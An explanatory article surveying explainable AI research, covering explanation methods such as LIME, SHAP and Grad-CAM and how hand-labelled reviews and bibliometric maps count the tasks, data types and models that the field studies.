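# Which tasks and data types explainable AI research studies, and what it leaves out

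## What explainable AI explains, and what the studies count

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs and workings of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Many of these models combine millions of numbers in ways that nobody can follow by reading them, and researchers call these models black boxes. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms a human can understand. Like much of the field, they use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Some researchers distinguish the two words but do not agree on the difference.

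When a bank rejects a loan application because a model scored it as too risky, an explanation could help the applicant understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change to get a different answer next time (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*). *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) cites the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act as requiring US lenders to give reasons. The law is less settled in the EU, where Wachter and colleagues hold that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains no legally binding right to an explanation, while an official EU working party read it as requiring explanations of specific decisions.

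*CheXNet* (2017) presents a neural network that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia, along with a coloured overlay marking the areas most indicative of the disease. A radiologist has good reason to want that overlay, because a network can get the right label from the wrong evidence. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% of the images from the other, so the hospital system alone strongly predicted pneumonia. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, the network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. A rule that ignored the image and used only each system's pneumonia rate scored 0.861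 on images from the original two.

The same team then trained another network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from one hospital system. Overlays for this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The overlays show that the token was available as a clue, but not whether the pneumonia networks used it. When the researchers built training sets with larger and larger gaps in pneumonia rates between hospitals, scores rose on images from the same hospitals but not on images from elsewhere, as expected if the pneumonia networks relied on such clues.

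### Task, data, model and explanation

Reviews of XAI papers sort them by several properties that readers often confuse. The *task* is what the explained model does: classification (choosing a label), regression (predicting a number), control (choosing actions) or generation (producing text, images, sound or video). The *data type*, or modality, is the form of the model's input. The *kind of model* is the type of system that turns the input into the output, such as a neural network or a collection of decision trees. The *form of explanation* is what the person sees.

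| | Refused loan | Labelled chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classification: good or bad risk | Classification: pneumonia or not |
| Data type | Table of the applicant's details | Image |
| Kind of model | For example, a collection of decision trees | Convolutional neural network |
| Form of explanation | The income at which the bank would have lent | Coloured overlay on the image |

The two models perform the same task on different types of data, so they belong to the same category when studies count tasks but not when they count data types. If the bank's model set a credit limit in pounds, its task would become regression, though its data would stay the same. If the hospital's model wrote a report, its task would be generation, still with an image as input. Knowing that many XAI papers concern images is therefore not enough to know what the models did with those images.

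The vocabulary is confusing. In the scheme of Nauta and colleagues, "text" and "graph" are each both a type of data and a type of explanation, and a decision tree can be either the model being explained or the means of explaining one. Their labels for tasks are classification, regression, policy learning (their term for control) and "other", so a model that writes prose falls under "other". Two further terms apply across the table's categories. A *generative model* is one whose task is generation, and a *sequence model* is one whose input or output is ordered. A sales forecaster is a sequence model, and a chatbot's language model is both.

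### What an explanation looks like

*Feature attribution* gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. One widely known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It works by experiment on a single case:

1. Break the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches in a photograph.
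2. Make many altered copies with some of the pieces missing, and run the model on each copy.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original, and keep only a handful of pieces.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the original model f near the case being explained, π defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity in g. In the paper's medical illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

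Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times and there was no comparison group, so seeing the predictions a second time may explain part of the change, though probably not most of it.

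SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, explains a prediction by dividing the difference between it and the model's average output among the input features. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants an average approval score of 70 and gives one applicant 35. SHAP might assign −30 to income, −10 to existing debts and +5 to years in the same job, which add up to the 35-point drop. A feature's effect can depend on which others have already been included, so SHAP averages its effect over every possible order. This average is the feature's Shapley value, which comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods have the same underlying form, a baseline plus one contribution per feature. They also proved that only one set of contributions meets three conditions they thought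 desirable, and that LIME's usual settings do not produce it. Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation. A common shortcut assumes that the features are independent of one another, which income and debt are not.

An image has too many pixels for a list of scores, so researchers draw the attribution over the picture as a *heatmap*, also called a saliency map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method of the same name that makes heatmaps for convolutional networks, which are image models whose layers detect visual patterns and record on a coarse grid where each pattern occurs. For a chosen label, such as "pneumonia", Grad-CAM computes how much the label's score would change if the values on each grid rose slightly, and averages these changes into one weight per grid. It then adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result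 to cover the image. The method needs no retraining, but unlike LIME it needs access to the network's internal values. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to classifiers and to networks that caption pictures or answer questions about them.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same.

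A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed input for which the model would have given a different output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 learns that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. Finding a counterfactual requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but the smallest change may be impossible for the applicant, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals.

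Explanations can also take the form of *rules*. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what data-protection law demands of explanations, includes a credit decision explained by an if–then rule with five conditions, among them a low checking-account value and low savings, leading to "bad credit class". A second rule says that if the checking-account value rises past a threshold and everything else stays the same, the class becomes good. This second rule is also a counterfactual. Nauta and colleagues sort explanations by format and have no separate category for counterfactuals, so their labels don't show which explanations are counterfactuals.

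*Prototypes* are typical examples that the model compares with the new case. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier built on this idea. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes each prototype as corresponding to a patch of a training image. The network measures how closely the new image matches each patch and adds up the weighted similarities for each label. For an X-ray, the explanation would point to a shadow in the lung and a similar shadow in an earlier patient's X-ray.

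The literature also distinguishes *local* explanations, which concern one output, from *global* ones, which concern the model as a whole. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists users' questions that call for each kind, such as "Why did you do that?" (local) and "When do you fail?" (global). The distinction is not sharp, because a well-chosen set of local explanations can give a picture of the whole model, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe a procedure for choosing such a set.

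Explanations also differ in whether they are added after training or built into the model. Researchers produce a *post-hoc* explanation for an already trained model, using methods such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. With a *built-in* explanation, the model's own structure is readable, as in ProtoPNet or a short list of rules. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for built-in explanations because a post-hoc one must be wrong somewhere, since if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. Rudin's evidence includes a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes, yet predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in US courts that takes more than 130 inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues had defended post-hoc explanations because many of the best classifiers of the time were unreadable, and because a method that works on any model lets people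 compare models of different kinds. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model does, as opposed to how convincing it looks.

### From expert systems to deep learning

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the aim of explainable AI to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed programs that would reason over statements in a formal language, so that people could follow and correct them. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied rules elicited from specialists, came close to this. MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, let a physician question both its advice and its reasoning, according to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024). Expert systems lost popularity in the 1990s, largely because specialists' knowledge was hard to write down, and neural networks,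 which learn from examples, offered no rules to inspect. Van Lent and colleagues introduced the abbreviation XAI in 2004, but it caught on only after the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took it up. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) record that the agency formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and funded research from 2017 to 2021. The briefing for applicants, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set challenge problems in data analysis and in autonomy, so the programme covered machines that act as well as models that label data. Meanwhile, deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had produced powerful image classifiers that nobody could interpret. The explanation methods LIME and Grad-CAM appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the number of XAI papers climbed steeply.

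### How studies of the literature choose and count papers

No one has read all those papers, so any figure for what the field studies comes from a sample. In a *hand-labelled review*, people read each paper and record the same properties for every one. Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve computer-science conferences, 2014 to 2020, for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and removed workshop papers, tutorials and similar items, which left 494. Of these, 361 were original work that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a machine-learning model, including 312 that introduced a new method. Readers can work out a model's task even when the abstract doesn't state it, but reading takes so long that samples are limited to hundreds of papers and the results are delayed.

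A *database map*, or bibliometric study, covers more papers in less depth. Researchers export thousands of records from a citation database such as Scopus or Web of Science, and software counts keywords, journals or countries and groups terms that often occur together. Nobody reads the papers. The keyword "medical imaging" might come from a paper on labelling X-rays or one on generating them, and authors sometimes leave out keywords for things their colleagues would take for granted.

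A *review of reviews*, or tertiary review, is based on other surveys. Schwalbe and Finzel drew on more than 50 surveys, while *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (van Mourik, Jutte and colleagues, 2024) covers only systematic reviews. Such a review can cover a large literature quickly, but it inherits the gaps in the surveys it uses. A famous method can appear in dozens of those surveys, so a count of mentions measures a method's fame as much as the amount of research on it. The review's own publication delay also adds to the delays of the surveys. Schwalbe and Finzel note that one survey of surveys from 2020 included nothing later than 2018.

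A survey's search terms affect which papers it counts. The search by Nauta and colleagues would match a word in the full titles of the LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM papers, but not in the titles of *CheXNet* or the hospital study by Zech and colleagues, although both used heatmaps to inspect X-ray classifiers. Rudin notes that many papers on interpretable models, across many disciplines, have neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" in the title. A narrower search misses more papers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, began by searching Google Scholar for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning". None of these phrases matches "mechanistic interpretability", the name for research into the internal computations by which a neural network produces its behaviour. The review also checked the reference lists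 of the papers it found, which recovers some of the missing work, but it excluded anything without peer review, including preprints and AI companies' research posts.

The choice of venues and years also affects which papers are counted. Nauta and colleagues drew their sample from twelve conferences, of which two are devoted to computer vision, one to language, and none to speech or robotics. The sample excludes a paper by Wachter and colleagues with "explanations" in its title because it was published in a law journal. The sample also ends in 2020, before ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made text generation an everyday use of AI. Nauta and colleagues allow a paper several labels on the same property, so one that tries its method on both photographs and text counts under both, and the percentages for data types can add up to more than 100.

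## Reviews whose authors read and labelled each paper

Nauta and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed hand-labelled count of XAI research. Their percentages are shares of the 312 conference papers, published from 2014 to 2020, that introduced a new way of explaining a model. In *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Islam and colleagues (2022) sorted 137 articles by what the explained system was for. Both reviews found that most explanations concern single outputs and that researchers explain neural networks more often than any other model, but the reviews differ widely on how much more often.

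### Twelve conferences, 2014 to 2020

| Property | Most common label | Share of the 312 papers | Papers, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task of the explained model | Classification | 63% | 197 |
| Kind of model | Neural network | 75% | 234 |
| Scope of the explanation | A single output | 64% | 200 |
| Form of the explanation | Feature-importance scores | 27% | 84 |

The paper counts in the last column are calculated from rounded percentages, so each may be off by one or two. The most common data types are images, text and tables. Time series, video, graphs and user–item matrices (records of which customer bought or rated which product) are less common.

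The form of explanation looks the least concentrated of the four properties partly because the labels separate similar forms. The second most common form is the heatmap, and the third is what Nauta and colleagues call localization, which marks parts of the input as relevant or irrelevant without scoring them, for example by drawing a box around the relevant part of a photograph. The three most common forms all show which parts of the input mattered, so a reviewer who used one label for feature attribution would report a share well above 27%. The form also depends on the data. Most papers that produce heatmaps use images, and most that produce written explanations use text, while feature-importance scores occur with every type of data.

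Three-quarters of the papers explain neural networks, and Nauta and colleagues attribute this to the networks' opacity and strong performance. The label "other" covers 17% of papers, usually because they present their own model, built to make a particular kind of prediction explainable. Another label covers the 15% that offer methods their inventors say work on any model. The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper can have several labels.

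The review offers two possible reasons for the emphasis on single outputs. Users and developers may care more about particular decisions than about the model as a whole, or global methods may be harder to invent. The counts don't show which reason is right, since both would produce the same percentages. About 30% of the papers explain some property of the whole model, such as which features matter most across all its predictions. Very few build a second, readable model that imitates the black box. Nauta and colleagues suspect that researchers avoid this approach because nothing guarantees that the imitation reaches its answers in the same way as the original.

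The sample also includes 49 papers, not counted among the 312, that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one. About 40 of them (82%) explain single outputs, compared with 64% of the 312, a larger difference than chance would readily produce in groups of this size. This suggests that researchers who used existing methods concentrated on single outputs even more than those who invented them. One reason may be that single-output explanations are probably easier to apply and to compare with one another.

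The sample starts in 2014 but contains only five papers from that year and three from 2015. The number of papers rose steadily from 2016 and jumped in 2018, so the percentages mostly describe the last few years of the period. The most papers came from NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference.

These figures may not hold for papers published elsewhere. Nauta and colleagues warn that their statistics on tasks "might be highly influenced by our selection of publication venues", though in the paper's supplement they call the twelve conferences representative enough to support conclusions about the XAI literature as a whole. It is safer to follow the warning. All twelve hold the top grade in a widely used ranking of computer-science conferences, and none is a speech or robotics conference, so the sample probably misses much of the work on audio and on control. Sampling error matters less.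 If the 312 papers were a random draw from a much larger literature, the 63% for classification would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The second review shows that the choice of venues can shift a share by far more than that.

### 137 articles sorted by application

Islam and colleagues recorded each article's field, such as healthcare or transport, and its application within that field. These applications do not match the previous review's tasks. "Decision support" covers systems that advise someone such as a doctor or a judge, and it could involve classification, regression or neither. "Supervised tasks" is a general heading for models that learn from labelled examples. The table below totals the articles for each application across all fields. Its last column comes from matching the articles listed under each application with those listed under neural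 networks.

| Application | Articles | Of these, listed under neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 36 | 13 |
| Image processing | 27 | 21 |
| Supervised tasks | 24 | 6 |
| Recommender systems | 15 | 7 |
| All others | 35 | 12 |
| Total | 137 | 59 |

Neural networks appear in 78% of the articles on image processing and in 35% of the rest, so a sample with more image papers will also tend to have more papers on neural networks. Two of the twelve conferences in the other review are on computer vision, which probably helped raise its figure for neural networks to 75%.

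The 59 articles make up 43% of the total, but that figure understates the share that studied neural networks. Going by the references in the review's table of models, 28 of the 137 articles have no model listed, in many cases because their methods work on any model. Three of the 28 used Grad-CAM, which only works on neural networks, so the table missed some neural-network articles. Among the 109 articles with at least one model listed, the share rises to 54%. That is still well below 75%, even with a margin of error of about nine points for a group this small.

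Part of the remaining difference is in the range of models. The sample of Islam and colleagues includes 14 uses of fuzzy or neuro-fuzzy models, which reason with graded conditions such as "fairly high temperature" instead of sharp cut-offs. Fuzzy systems have their own journals and conferences, and none of these is among the twelve that Nauta and colleagues searched. Neural networks account for roughly half of the articles in Islam and colleagues' wider sample, but a researcher who reads only the leading machine-learning conferences would conclude that XAI is overwhelmingly about them.

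Only one of the 137 articles has natural language processing as its application, and it explains a fuzzy model. This count is a poor measure of how much XAI research dealt with text, which is one of the three leading types of data in the conference sample. Some of the contrast comes from the venues, since the twelve conferences include a major one on language. The rest comes from whether papers were classified by application or by data type. A system that uses customers' comments to suggest films has text as its input, but a reviewer sorting by application would put it under recommender systems.

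Almost half of the articles (65) belong to no particular field. Of the other 72, healthcare accounts for 30, industry for 10 and transport for six. Finance and the courts have only three each, although loan refusals and predictions of re-offending are common examples in writing about XAI. Islam and colleagues conclude that sensitive areas such as finance and the judicial system have received too little attention compared with healthcare and industry.

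Their list of explanation methods has about 100 entries, and around five in six of them appear in only one article. SHAP and Grad-CAM are the most common, with seven articles each, followed by LIME with five. Researchers thus kept inventing or adapting methods while working on a fairly narrow set of problems, and the number of named methods is a poor measure of the variety of models or outputs that they can explain.

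### How concentrated the models are

A single percentage, such as the share of neural networks, ignores how the remaining papers are distributed. A concentration index takes every category into account. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the different kinds of model, the index is the sum of their squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is the probability that two uses picked at random (with the first put back before the second is drawn) involve the same kind of model. It equals 1 if every use involves the same kind and 1/n if all n kinds are equally common. Economists call the same measure the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same H.

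The published counts of Islam and colleagues come to 142 uses, more than the number of articles because some articles explain several models.

| Kind of model | Uses | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 63 | 0.444 | 0.197 |
| Ensembles (many models combined, usually decision trees) | 21 | 0.148 | 0.022 |
| Single decision trees | 10 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| Fuzzy models | 9 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
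| Support vector machines (which draw a boundary between classes) | 8 | 0.056 | 0.003 |
| Unsorted | 7 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| Linear models | 6 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| Nearest-neighbour models (which compare a case with similar ones) | 6 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| Neuro-fuzzy models | 5 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Case-based reasoning (which adapts solutions from past cases) | 4 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Bayesian models (which reason with probabilities) | 3 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
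| Total | 142 | 1 | 0.239 |

H, the sum of the squared shares, is about 0.24, so the eleven categories are about as concentrated as four equally common ones would be (1/0.239 ≈ 4.2). Neural networks account for 82% of H. The applications are more evenly spread. Adding up each application across fields and doing the same calculation gives 0.16, equivalent to about six equally common applications.

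The published counts contain some errors. The row for neural networks gives 63 uses but lists 59 articles, perhaps because a few articles use more than one network. The row for support vector machines gives eight uses but lists eleven articles. Using the lists instead of the printed counts hardly changes the index, which becomes 0.23, or about 4.4 equally common kinds.

The choice of categories matters much more. "Neural networks" covers convolutional networks for images, recurrent networks that read sequences step by step, and networks that learn to act by trial and error. Methods that explain one of these may not work on another. If the 63 uses were split evenly into three such groups, the index would drop to 0.11, equivalent to about nine equally common kinds. Merging single trees with ensembles, most of which consist of trees, would raise it to 0.26. An index is therefore much more useful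 for comparing samples that share the same categories than for describing a single sample. Nauta and colleagues used different categories, including one for methods that work on any model, so the same calculation on their sample would not give a comparable number.

A high index does not by itself show neglect either. If most of the models whose workings people cannot follow are neural networks, researchers have good reason to spend most of their effort there. Showing neglect would require comparing each kind of model's share of research with how widely people use it or how much harm its errors do. Neither review collected figures on use or harm.

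Nauta and colleagues observe that the three most common labels for each property cover the majority of papers. This is informative for data types, which have nine labels, and forms of explanation, which have fourteen. It is less informative for tasks, which have only four, because the top three would account for three-quarters of the labels assigned even if papers were spread evenly.

### Reviews published since

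Both reviews are from 2022, and neither covers work from after the release of ChatGPT. Repeating the conference search for later years with the same labels would show whether the shares have changed, but no hand-labelled review from 2024 to 2026 seems to have done this for the field as a whole. The newer reviews cover particular models, users or forms of presentation, so the most common type of data differs between them.

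*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) covers models that combine several types of data and rely on attention, a mechanism by which a neural network weighs the parts of its input against one another. Language is the most common type of data, followed by vision. This ranking differs from the earlier review's, but the two are hard to compare for three reasons. The newer review includes only multimodal models, many of which pair language with another type of data. It takes its data types from Nauta and colleagues but groups time series with tables and gives audio its own category. It also records the types of data in a model's output and intermediate steps, whereas the earlier review considered only the input. A system that captions photographs would therefore count only towards images in the earlier review, but towards both images and language in the newer one.

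The most common data type depends on which papers a review includes. In the 82 studies covered by *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), tables are the most common, followed by images, and only four studies involve text. *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification* categorises 130 papers, all on image classification because the review includes no others. Pooling such reviews would show a great deal of work on image classification, some of it included only because reviewers had searched for it specifically.

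There is better evidence of continuity in the form of explanation. In *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of the screens and tools through which people see explanations, feature importance is again the most common method, followed by counterfactual explanations and Shapley values. Neural networks are again the most common kind of model, with 51 entries. It is unclear whether counterfactuals have become more common, because the earlier conference review had no separate label for them. But feature importance ranks first in both reviews, despite their different samples and the several years between them, so the earlier ranking is less likely to have resulted from the choice of the twelve conferences.

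Nauta and colleagues published their labels for every paper, which made an update possible. Ecosyste.ms' *Collection of Explainable AI Methods*, an index page for the project, describes how outsiders can add papers by filling in a form with the paper's labels, which a second person checks before the entry appears. As of early 2024, however, the collection had last changed in November 2023. Even with more additions, it would not reveal a trend unless contributors searched systematically, because people tend to add papers they know or wrote.

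The volume of new papers helps explain why nobody has repeated the exercise by hand. The twelve conferences produced 361 relevant papers in seven years, whereas *Position* (2026), which used a language model to label papers, analysed 617 from three conferences in 2023 and 2024. *Position* searched for its keywords in abstracts instead of titles, so the two figures exaggerate the growth, but they still show roughly how much reading a new hand-labelled review would involve.

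The hand-labelled evidence therefore does not show the current shares for tasks and data types. The 63% figure for classification is a good estimate for leading conferences up to 2020, but anyone who applies it to XAI research in 2026 is assuming that six years of work on language models did not change that share.

### How far to trust the labels

Two people who read the same paper can still disagree about it. Nauta and colleagues tested this by having two reviewers decide independently whether each of 81 papers belonged in the sample. They agreed on 68, or 84%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so the team also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

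kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.625, which implies that the reviewers would have agreed on about 57% of the papers by chance. The first reviewer had been unsure about most of the 81 papers, so agreement on ordinary papers was probably higher. When the two reviewers disagreed or were both unsure, the team discussed the paper before deciding.

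The main result would change only if the reviewers had made many mistakes about which papers to include, mostly in the same direction. If they had wrongly left out forty papers that introduced new methods, none of them about classifiers, the share for classification would be 56% instead of 63%, still a majority.

The kappa applies only to the decision to include a paper. Nauta and colleagues give no measure of agreement for the labels, so it is unknown how often two readers would have chosen the same task or data type. Some papers are hard to label. A network that answers questions about photographs by picking from a fixed list of answers is a classifier, but a reviewer might reasonably file it under "other". A recommender that predicts how many stars a customer will give a film performs regression, while one that only ranks films fits none of the named tasks. The team divided the papers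 among its members, so most papers had only one reader, and the readers did not consult appendices. The first author later rechecked the labels for how each paper tested its explanations, but the check, as described, did not cover the task or data labels.

Papers can have several labels, which makes the published percentages easy to misread. In the conference sample, 63% of papers explain classifiers and 64% explain single outputs. Because these figures add up to 127%, at least 27% of the papers must do both, and at most 63% can. The minimum falls to 2% if the model must also be a neural network. The real overlap between classifiers and single outputs is probably much closer to the maximum, because a classifier's decision about one case is a natural thing to explain, but separate percentages cannot confirm this. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the 2020 review by Vilone and Longo, has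 the same problem because one paper can appear in several branches of its classification.

Hand-labelled reviews have a clear advantage over published totals here, because labels recorded for each paper can show which properties occur together. Matching two lists of articles revealed the link between image processing and neural networks in the sample of Islam and colleagues, although their tables list the two properties separately. With the public labels from the conference review, someone could count the papers that explain a single output of a neural classifier and track that number from year to year.

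Such a recount could not recover distinctions that the reviewers never recorded. The conference sample already included models that generate text or images. The papers that Nauta and colleagues cite for their methods of testing explanations include studies of machine translation, dialogue systems and networks that produce pictures of faces. Because the scheme puts these tasks under "other", someone would have to reread the 312 papers to find out how many dealt with generative models.

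## Counts made from databases and by language models

Database maps and counts made by language models extend to later years than the hand-labelled reviews. But none of the counts below recorded which task the explained model performed, so they can't update the 63% figure for classification.

### How keyword and citation maps work

A map begins as a table, A, with one row for each article and one column for each keyword. A cell contains 1 if the article has the keyword and 0 if it doesn't. The product AᵀA, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A (the same table with rows and columns swapped), gives the number of articles in which each pair of keywords occurs together. *Co-word analysis* groups keywords using these counts. The product AAᵀ gives the number of keywords that each pair of articles shares. The same calculations can be done with cited works in place of keywords. *Co-citation analysis* groups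 works that articles tend to cite together, and *bibliographic coupling* groups articles that cite the same works.

Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, grouped the same XAI articles twice, once by their references and once by their keywords. Each time they followed roughly these steps:

1. Measure how similar each pair of articles is. If two articles cite a and b works and have c of them in common, their similarity is c/√(ab), so two articles with 40 references each, 10 of them shared, score 0.25. For keywords, rare ones count for more. A keyword that appears in n of N articles gets the weight ln(N/n), which is 0.69 if half the articles use it and 4.6 if one in a hundred does.
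2. Link every article to the ten articles most similar to it.
3. Run a clustering algorithm, which looks for sets of articles with more links among themselves than chance would produce. The result depends on the random order in which the algorithm takes the articles, so run it several times and keep the links whose two articles usually land in the same set.
4. Label each set with its most characteristic keywords or references.

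Nobody chooses the groups in advance, and authors list model types, explanation methods and diseases as keywords, so one group can mix all three.

### What the maps found

*A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* (Alonso et al., 2018), the first large map of XAI, put fuzzy logic near the centre of the field. It used an October 2017 Scopus search for titles and keywords containing "interpretab", "comprehensib", "understandab", "explainab" or "self-explanat", and kept 3,737 publications from 2000 to 2017 in computer science, mathematics and engineering. Of these, 1,054 (28%) also matched "fuzz", though the abstract gives the share as "about one third".

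That share depends heavily on the search words. The same search also returned unrelated research on readable software, a scale for rating the quality of aerial images, and a much-cited study of students who explain their own steps while solving problems. It probably missed work on neural networks, since it doesn't match "explaining", "interpreting" or "explanations", the words used in the titles of the LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM papers. Fuzzy-logic researchers had written about "interpretability" since 1999. They form two compact clusters in the co-citation map, apart from the other XAI authors, so a reader who started in fuzzy logic could easily have missed the rest of XAI, and vice versa.

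For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) searched for 20 terms, from "xai" to "saliency", rather than a single word. Jacovi kept a paper only if its title and abstract together contained at least two of the terms, because requiring only one let in too many unrelated papers. This gave 3,101 papers. Of 100 chosen at random, 99 were about XAI. Jacovi then added 766 papers from lists compiled by other researchers, 648 picked by hand from the works the collection cited most, and 709 found by following citations and applying the two-term rule again. Removing 25 mistakes left 5,199 papers.

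The keyword search missed more than a quarter of the papers (1,414), which came instead from the compiled lists and hand-picking. The 99% figure means that nearly everything the search found belonged in the collection, but it doesn't measure how much the search missed. Jacovi warns that the collection still favours computer science, influential papers and authors who describe their work as XAI.

Aria and colleagues used a much narrower search. They asked Scopus for English-language journal articles with "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI" in the title. Scopus returned 3,629, published from 2017 to 2025, and 3,488 of them had enough keywords and references to analyse. The keywords produced 29 themes, including these:

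| Leading keywords of the theme | Articles | Share of 3,488 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest; receiver operating characteristic | 390 | 11% |
| Explainability; explanation; artificial intelligence | 312 | 9% |
| Cybersecurity; intrusion detection | 305 | 9% |
| Grad-CAM; transfer learning | 267 | 8% |
| Natural language processing; large language model | 218 | 6% |
| Magnetic resonance imaging; brain tumour | 190 | 5% |
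| Remote sensing; spatial analysis | 183 | 5% |
| XGBoost; gradient boosting; Shapley values | 149 | 4% |
| Plant diseases; agriculture | 36 | 1% |

Transfer learning means adapting a network trained on one dataset to another, usually because the new dataset is small. XGBoost is a program that builds ensembles of decision trees. Most of the 29 themes name an application, and the rest include photovoltaics, concrete mixtures and infrared inspection of eggs.

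Grouping the same articles by their references instead produces 22 groups. The four largest hold 45% of the articles and draw on surveys and conceptual papers (475 articles), visual explanations for deep networks (434), tree ensembles (380), and LIME and SHAP (284). The themes on Grad-CAM, brain tumours and plant disease come from the visual-explanation group, and those on remote sensing, XGBoost and financial fraud come from the tree-ensemble group. These journal articles thus apply a small set of explanation techniques to a wide range of subjects. A long list of applications is weak evidence that XAI researchers explain many kinds of output, because explaining a tumour classifier with Grad-CAM is much the same problem as explaining a leaf-disease classifier.

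The two groupings are almost unrelated. Over random pairs of articles, the correlation between shared references and shared keywords is only 0.04. Two articles can use the same method and cite the same papers, yet share no keywords because one is about lungs and the other is about leaves.

The boundaries between themes are also unstable. Aria and colleagues compared repeated runs with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than by chance. Single runs of the keyword clustering agreed at 0.45. Changing the number of neighbours in step 2 from ten to five or twenty lowered the average agreement to 0.31. Scopus records the same cited work in several spellings, and after the team merged these, the new groups based on references agreed with the old ones at only 0.09. The figure of 267 is therefore the size of one cluster under one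 set of choices, not the number of articles that use Grad-CAM.

For the same reason, a map gives only a rough idea of data types. The themes whose leading keywords clearly concern images (Grad-CAM, brain scans, eye scans and plant leaves) contain 547 articles, or 16%. Adding remote sensing, COVID-19 and a small medical imaging theme, which probably mix images with other data, raises the share to 25%. Each article belongs to at most one theme, so an article that explains malware detection from images would probably be counted under cybersecurity and left out of both figures.

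### Maps of finance, security and XAI in general

Maps of a single application show a similar concentration. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in finance*, Rejeb, Rejeb and Treiblmaier (2026) analysed 90 articles from Scopus and Web of Science using co-word analysis and BERTopic, a program that uses a language model to convert texts into lists of numbers and then groups texts whose numbers are close. The largest topic was credit risk and financial decision support. In their own account of the project, *Opening the Black Box of Financial AI*, they call it "striking how dominant this area remains". Smaller topics include asset pricing, automated valuation and the forecasting of sovereign risk. Several of these involve predicting a number, often from a time series, so finance offers XAI researchers tasks other than accepting or refusing a loan, though they have studied them less.

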